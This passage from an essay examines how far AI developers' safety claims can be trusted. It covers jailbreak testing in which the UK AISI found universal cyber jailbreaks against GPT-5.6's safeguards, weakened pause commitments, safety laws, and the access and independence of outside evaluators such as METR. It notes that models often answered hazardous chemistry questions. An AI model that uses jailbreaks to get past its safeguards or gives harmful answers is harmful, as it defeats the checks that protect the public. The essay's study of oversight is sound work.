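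The card's least flattering safeguard result is easy to miss because it appears far below the six opening points that OpenAI considers most important. The card calls the safeguards OpenAI's "most robust yet", but it also reports that AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in every round of testing, often within hours. A universal jailbreak is a method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expects more testing to find similar ones.

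OpenAI's search for jailbreaks used over 700,000 chip-hours of computing. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. That 0% applies only to the attack OpenAI already knew about. AISI's results are a better guide to what a skilled attacker would find next, although its testers could see how the safeguards had classified each request, which a real attacker could not.

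### Surveys of developers' documents

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares nine developers. Seven outside experts graded them on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey, with evidence up to 3 June. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. The American company xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind higher for sharing information than for assessing risk. Anthropic got a B+ for sharing information, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B−. All three got a C+ for assessing risk. The reviewers also found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions.

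The institute has long campaigned for stronger action against catastrophic AI risks, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Only five of the nine companies answered the survey. Mistral objected that the index penalises models that customers can download and fit with their own safeguards. The grades are judgements about companies' practices and do not measure what share of their safety claims is false.

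Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. They scored the detail of the evaluations on seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation, to 3, for enough detail to understand the result properly. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64.

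The sampling method exaggerates this gap. The researchers searched for outside papers that evaluated models on these subjects, so they would seldom have included a paper with no such evaluation. They included developers' reports regardless of content and gave a report 0 on any subject it left out. The comparison shows that developers leave out a great deal, but not that outsiders would do better if they had to cover every subject.

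Developers have mostly stopped reporting environmental costs, although they had shown that they could. Reports on four models released in the third quarter of 2022 averaged 2.25 for environmental costs, while those on 11 models from the same quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Of ten people interviewed from organisations that build models, one said that companies did not want to "make themselves look bad". Another said that evaluations often happen only if they help a product, affect the business or satisfy a regulation.

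The study left out biological weapons and similar dangers, and it checked whether developers reported an evaluation without assessing whether the evaluation was sound. Poor documentation is also common outside the subjects it covered. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test.

These surveys do not show how often developers' published tests support their safety conclusions. The essay *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* addresses that question more directly. It calls the evaluations in OpenAI's system cards "a mixed bag" and criticizes the framework for giving almost no guidance on how to run them or how certain OpenAI must be. This is one critic's judgement of the 2025 framework, but the GPT-5.6 card fits it fairly well. The card gives clear thresholds in biology but much less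 detail about the failed cyberattacks.

### What the frameworks say about rivals

Some developers' safety rules take competition into account. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework saying that if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. According to The Decoder, the adjustment must also not raise the overall level of risk. OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

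Anthropic went further. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had originally promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced that promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. They apply to models that could take over the work of its researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress:

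- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay.

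These commitments do not cover a close race against a rival with weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but does not promise to. Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race predicts that teams take the least care in this situation, when they are almost level and can see one another's strength.

Google DeepMind's position is less clear. The Future of Life Institute lists it with Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that have weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. The Institute says that some of these four companies cited conditions about competitors, but it doesn't say which companies did.

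Anthropic calls its reason a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a similar argument that OpenAI made that December, when it called for developers to agree on common limits because a company that holds back alone can fall behind.

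The argument is plausible, but a company that uses it has to judge whether its rivals are dangerous enough to justify going ahead, and it profits if it decides they are. Anthropic wrote that the situation had not yet arisen. thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

The clauses are unusually direct evidence of competitive pressure. The RAF never said that how carefully it checked its pilots' claims would depend on how carefully the Germans checked theirs. But the clauses are evidence about which precautions developers will take, not about the honesty of their test results, since a company can weaken its promises and still report every score accurately.

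### Time for testing and late reports

Evidence that competition has shortened safety testing is mixed. The Decoder mentions reports from 2025 that OpenAI had significantly cut its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI said it relied more on automated tests because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and its tests had to keep up. Its announcement of the 2025 framework said experts would still examine some questions in depth. Automation can save time without making a test worse, but finding the best way to draw out a new model's abilities may still take people weeks.

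Four private companies began looking for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 on 3 June 2026, 36 days before OpenAI published the model's system card. OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release. More frequent testing is not always better. In 2024 Anthropic extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led staff to repeat evaluations instead of improving them.

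Some safety reports have come late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing the release as experimental, and published the first model card for it about three weeks later. OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 that April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, meaning one of the most advanced. Both explanations were plausible, but customers could use the models while outsiders had no safety report to examine.

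The people who test the models may also be under pressure. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Whether developers overstate danger

Developers may also gain by overstating danger, since a strong hacking result can be a selling point. In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive dismissed Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos Preview as marketing. Four months later, OpenAI issued a similar warning about Astra, a model it had not yet released.

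On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this finding and a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face as signs of growing risk. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests showed Astra had reached that level, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI announced it to customers two days later.

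The August statement needed much less evidence than the September one. A company can truthfully say that it "cannot rule out" an ability if it has run too few tests, as the example of ten failed break-ins shows. The September statement was a positive claim that Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

In July, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol below Critical and described the model's failures against well-protected software, which suggests that it does not routinely exaggerate danger to attract customers. The Astra finding also had downsides for OpenAI. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring uses about 20% more computing power. OpenAI says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage.

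These costs make it less likely that the warning was pure advertising, but most of the evidence for them comes from OpenAI. AISI's tests offer some outside support, since they suggest that OpenAI's models were improving at cyberattacks before Astra. The rise from 2 to 7 successes in 10 attempts is only suggestive, because two equally good models would differ by that much about 7% of the time. It is also not direct evidence about Astra. OpenAI probably believed its warning, though the warning probably also helped sales.

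### Laws against false safety statements

GovAI notes that developers' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage those risks. Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it and tell the truth about whether they do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company plans to comply with this law and with the EU's code of practice.

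SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model, so publishing the report three weeks after release would now be illegal for a model the law covers. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report.

The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that tested a model poorly and accurately reported a low score would therefore be hard to punish, unless it knew the score was misleading. A developer can also legally weaken its own framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. If the framework has a clause about competitors, a breach is even less likely, because the framework may then allow the developer to relax a safeguard.

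California's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer, which the law defines as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The maximum fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. The offences include giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a Commission request, but this rule does not cover press releases.

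To prove a safety statement was misleading, officials in any of these places would usually need to know what the developer's own tests showed. Much of that evidence is in internal documents such as OpenAI's Safeguards Report.

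## Outside evaluators of AI: access, independence and payment

A few outside evaluators have seen evidence that AI developers keep from the public, but only with the developers' consent, and anyone who wants to test an unreleased model has to ask the company that built it. Most of the people who corrected wartime claims needed no such permission. Lockwood's submariners already had the torpedoes they fired at the net, and GAO examined the Gulf War records for members of Congress without needing the manufacturers' approval.

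### METR's terms for testing GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI let METR send requests to the finished model and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI supplied a guide to setting up OpenAI's coding harness and updated its answers to a risk questionnaire. Outsiders who rerun a benchmark on the public model have much less access and information.

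In return, METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR wrote. METR had an informal understanding that they would check only for confidential material, and it says that their review did not change its conclusions or tone. METR could freely publish anything that relied only on public information, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

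OpenAI's right to block publication mattered because METR relied on private information. METR's own measurement of Sol's time horizon was inconclusive, so it based its judgment that Sol could not fully automate AI research partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. If those scores had suggested the opposite, OpenAI could have stopped METR from publishing a conclusion based on them.

A developer with this right can hide a bad finding but can't turn it into a good one unless the evaluator gives in. Readers who trust METR can therefore give its reassurance about Sol some weight. They should give much less weight to the absence of a warning about another model, because they can't tell whether an evaluator found no problem, never tested the model or could not publish.

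### An assessment of four companies

The terms were better for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. They also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on what confidential information could be published, and then wrote the public report.

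None of the four companies had the right to approve the public text. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier contracts, but its later evaluation of Sol required OpenAI's approval again.

The companies still had two ways to keep findings from the public. They could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned a deletion only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. They could also leave the project without any announcement at any time before approving the use of their private information.

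If companies can leave an assessment silently, its report can give a distorted overall picture even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose ten companies join, evaluators find serious problems at three of them, and two of those three leave. The report will show problems at one company in eight (12.5%), although the true share was 30%. Readers of METR's report know that four companies stayed, but not whether others began and left.

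METR acknowledged that it depends on good relations with the companies and that this affected which deletions it challenged. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions, and evaluators have good reason to omit claims they can't defend. But a journalist or a rival would probably have published some of what METR left out.

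### Levels of access and assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, sets out four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors largely trust what the company tells them, and the paper says current practice in AI reaches no higher than this. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for advanced AI generally. For the leading developers, it recommends the second level as a near-term goal, at which auditors would see much more private information.

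Under the proposal, auditors would also choose their own measures of success instead of checking only the ones the company had picked, and their findings would lapse when the facts behind them changed. At present, most outside assessments rely on public information. When developers grant more access, they negotiate each contract individually and can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

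Some of the paper's contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI systems and could gain from more auditing. This is a reason to check their case for audits carefully, but it hardly affects their description of how weak current audits are.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose a separate scale for what evaluators may see. They match its three levels to phrases in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, which calls for "appropriate" access without defining it:

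| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough | Phrase in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send requests and read the answers | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | See some internal workings, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | Large gains in ability | "State of the art" |
| AL3 | See everything and retrain the model | Comprehensive | Step changes in ability | "More innovative" |

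The researchers matched the levels to the code's phrases based on their own reading. If regulators adopted that reading, "best practice" would mean the lowest of the three levels of access. METR's access to Sol itself was at that level, because METR could send requests and read the model's answers and reasoning but could not look inside the model. METR probably had more information than that level implies.

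Deeper access helps evaluators find abilities that a model does not show in ordinary use. They can examine its internal state for signs of a hidden ability, or retrain it to see what someone determined to misuse it could make it do. The public product's safeguards may hide these abilities from testers who have no other access.

Evaluators also need time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and Britain's AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while some other evaluations have lasted more than 20 working days. With more time, evaluators can design new tests, fix faulty ones and make more attempts. More attempts matter because a few failures are weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

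Access and independence do not always go together. Epoch AI has no special access when it reruns benchmarks on public models, but it needs nobody's approval to publish the scores. An evaluator with full access to a model's internals could work under a contract that lets the developer suppress the results.

### What the European code requires

The EU published the safety chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) in July 2025. Three of the nine people who led the drafting, Yoshua Bengio, Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung, also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*, so agreement between the two documents is not independent support for either.

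According to Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, the final version of the code made outside evaluation mandatory despite earlier talk of dropping the requirement. However, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, so outside evaluation is required only of developers that sign.

According to the wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can also claim an exemption from using outside evaluators if they can show that their model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if they cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

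The "similarly safe" exemption depends partly on whether the two models perform comparably on benchmarks. A developer whose poor testing produced a low score might therefore find it easier to avoid an outside test. The other exemption, for developers that find no suitable evaluator, gives them little reason to search hard. The European think tank interface proposed a stricter version that would require them to search for four weeks before they could qualify.

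The code also leaves it to developers to appoint their evaluators. Even if every evaluator is honest, developers can choose the one whose methods or temperament suit them best.

### Government testers

A government can pay for tests itself, and its evaluators do not need a developer's goodwill to keep operating. It can also test publicly downloadable models without asking the developer's permission. In July 2026 NIST's CAISI and Britain's AISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. One test measured how often the model could turn a known software flaw into a working attack.

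Governments can also commission tests that developers have never seen. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the data company Scale AI wrote with CAISI, which the government had recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The government chose the subject, and Scale AI keeps the questions secret so that models cannot train on them. Scale AI tested about 30 leading models. They typically answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised its possible harmful use.

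The arrangement is close to an operational test, because someone other than the developer writes the questions and scores the results. Scale AI has its own interest in promoting testing, since it builds testing tools for companies and governments and told FedScoop that it could produce similar tests in any field the government wanted. But it has no obvious reason to favour one developer's model.

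Washington's wider testing scheme is much harder to judge. On 3 August 2026 the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers the hacking abilities of American models. The White House did not release the document, the measures it uses or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the document was still secret more than five weeks after the announcement.

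Secrecy can protect test questions and keep attackers from learning about weaknesses, but those reasons don't clearly justify hiding the rules on who takes part and who may publish the results. The law governing the Pentagon's test office requires an unclassified annual report for Congress, while companies join the White House scheme voluntarily, under rules the public can't read. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith".

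### Whether CAISI is an interested party

CAISI is part of a government that regards China as a rival, and it has a further reason to find that Chinese models lag. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the Trump administration ordered CAISI's parent agency, NIST, to compare the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models with American ones. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department includes NIST, then presented the result as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI".

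According to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*, the evaluation compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, and the American models won in nearly every category. CAISI had published five reports on Chinese models since January 2025 when a writer in Just Security used them to argue that the United States should act directly to degrade China's AI developers.

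Some of CAISI's findings did not suit that purpose. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek V4 cost between 53% less and 41% more, depending on the task, than GPT-5.4 mini, which CAISI had picked because it was the American model that competed best on cost. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* describes that model's release as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry.

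These admissions make crude bias less likely, but they don't remove the conflict of interest. An agency can also gain attention and money by reporting that a rival is catching up. The best evidence for CAISI's rankings is its method, especially that it chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Outsiders can repeat its public tests on the same downloadable models, but they can't repeat the unpublished tests, on which DeepSeek V4 fell furthest behind.

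Political control over what CAISI publishes is a more serious problem than falsified scores. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites reports that officials had blocked CAISI from publishing assessments of models (Khanna, 2026). He also cites a report that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although the government had told it to study them in its own plan. One head of CAISI lost the job after four days, and the next resigned after three months.

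Khanna belongs to the opposition and relied on press reports, so his letter is weak evidence of why any of this happened. But if officials can decide which assessments are published, accurate reports can still give a misleading picture. CAISI's published comparisons would then have the same weakness as a developer's launch table, because readers couldn't tell how many results had been left out.

A joint test with Britain's AISI reduces the risk of error and the risk that one government will withhold a result. It does less to reduce the conflict of interest, because the United States and Britain are allies. The US Army and Navy, by contrast, had opposed interests when they agreed on Japanese shipping losses after the war. A comparable check on AI rankings would be a result signed by both American and Chinese testers.

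### An experiment on who pays the checker

The best causal evidence on payment comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the most polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial with the regulator, covering 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

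The old system already had formal safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the estimated cost of taking all the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking them.

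The researchers randomly chose about half of the factories for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat checks earned more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the best half.

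Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. The trial's main estimates imply these rates of compliance with the pollution limits:

| System | Within the limit according to auditors | Within the limit according to repeat checks | Overclaiming ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory chooses and pays the auditor | 84% | 56% | 1.5 |
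| Random assignment, central payment and repeat checks | 67% | 61% | 1.1 |

Under the old system, the ratio was close to the one for RAF claims over the whole Battle of Britain. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to 5.

Factories knew when the auditors were coming and could have run cleaner that day, so some of the low readings may have been accurate. This does not easily explain the readings for soot and dust. Under the old system, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings were. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

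Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system. The improvement therefore did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This estimate is less certain than the one for honesty, because a few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The cuts came from the worst polluters, which faced the heaviest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed.

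### What the trial can tell AI evaluators

The trial tested several changes together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from payment alone. Duflo and colleagues found that auditors reported much more pollution once the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, but they had not randomised its timing. They doubt that higher fees would have done much without the repeat checks, because auditors could have kept the extra money and carried on as before. They also warn that auditors and the engineers who checked them might have begun to collude if the arrangement had lasted more than two years.

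A pollution reading is also easier to check than a dangerous capability. The engineers could measure the same chimney with the same equipment about ten days later. Two honest evaluators of the same AI model may get very different results because they used different harnesses or treated cheating differently. A bonus for matching a second evaluator could therefore reward conformity as much as accuracy. Fixed testing rules would help, but they would also make the test easier for developers to prepare for.

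Random checks deter cheating best when each auditor does a lot of work. If an auditor falsifies ten visits and each has a 20% chance of being repeated, there is an 89% chance that at least one will be checked. For an AI evaluator who tests only three models a year and falsifies all three tests, the chance is 49%. To compensate, regulators could repeat a larger share of the tests, perhaps all of them for the most capable models.

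Gujarat's regulator could fine a factory, close it or have its electricity cut off, so accurate reports had consequences. Most AI evaluators lack such powers, and under a voluntary scheme, a developer that dislikes an accurate report can decline the next evaluation.

METR's account suggests that AI evaluators can depend on developers for access to unreleased models even when they don't depend on them for fees. A central fund would not solve that problem. The closest equivalent of Gujarat's reform would be for a regulator to choose the evaluator, require the developer to provide access, and let the evaluator publish its conclusions without the developer's approval. Brundage and colleagues propose milder safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.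 They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Gujarat's experience is a reason to prioritize that work, since the state's old rules on qualifications and rotation had not kept audits honest.

### Cost, secrecy and scarce expertise

Developers can object that outside testing is expensive and slow. Their staff have to prepare secure access and answer questions, and a company that delays a release by a month could lose its lead. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform in Gujarat cost $1,300 per factory and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water, but they call these figures far from definitive, and nobody can make a similar estimate of the value of preventing an AI disaster. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard rules and a single contact person to save staff time. Evaluators could also follow METR's four-company assessment, which looked at each company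 as a whole and was not tied to a product launch, so it did not need to delay any release.

The objection about secrecy is stronger. An evaluator who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out details of its design, and one who can retrain a model could use it for a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers could also accidentally pass ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries manage such risks with temporary accounts, records of who opened which file, and secure reading rooms. Some technical remedies are still awkward. Secure enclaves, for example, let outsiders analyse a model without copying it, but require everyone involved to be online at the same time.

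A developer can protect its secrets without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. In its assessment of four companies, METR let them remove private details but gave them no veto over the text. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a shortened report and giving the full one to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators. GAO did much the same after the Gulf War, but the public had to wait for most of the evidence. Such a delay would be much more harmful in AI, where a model may be obsolete within months.

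Scarce expertise may be the hardest problem to solve quickly. More than 30 audit firms took part in each year of the Gujarat trial, enough to make random assignment meaningful. If only two or three organisations can test a leading AI model, developers will soon know them all, and each organisation will have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developers. Waiting periods would make the shortage worse, because many people who know how to test these models have worked for the companies that build them.

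interface argues that a firm requirement for outside assessment would give new evaluators the certainty they need to enter the market, and that the EU's AI Office should accredit them. Brundage and colleagues propose letting several organisations share an audit, and a public body to inspect the auditors themselves. Accreditation alone would be a weak safeguard, since Gujarat's auditors were all certified.
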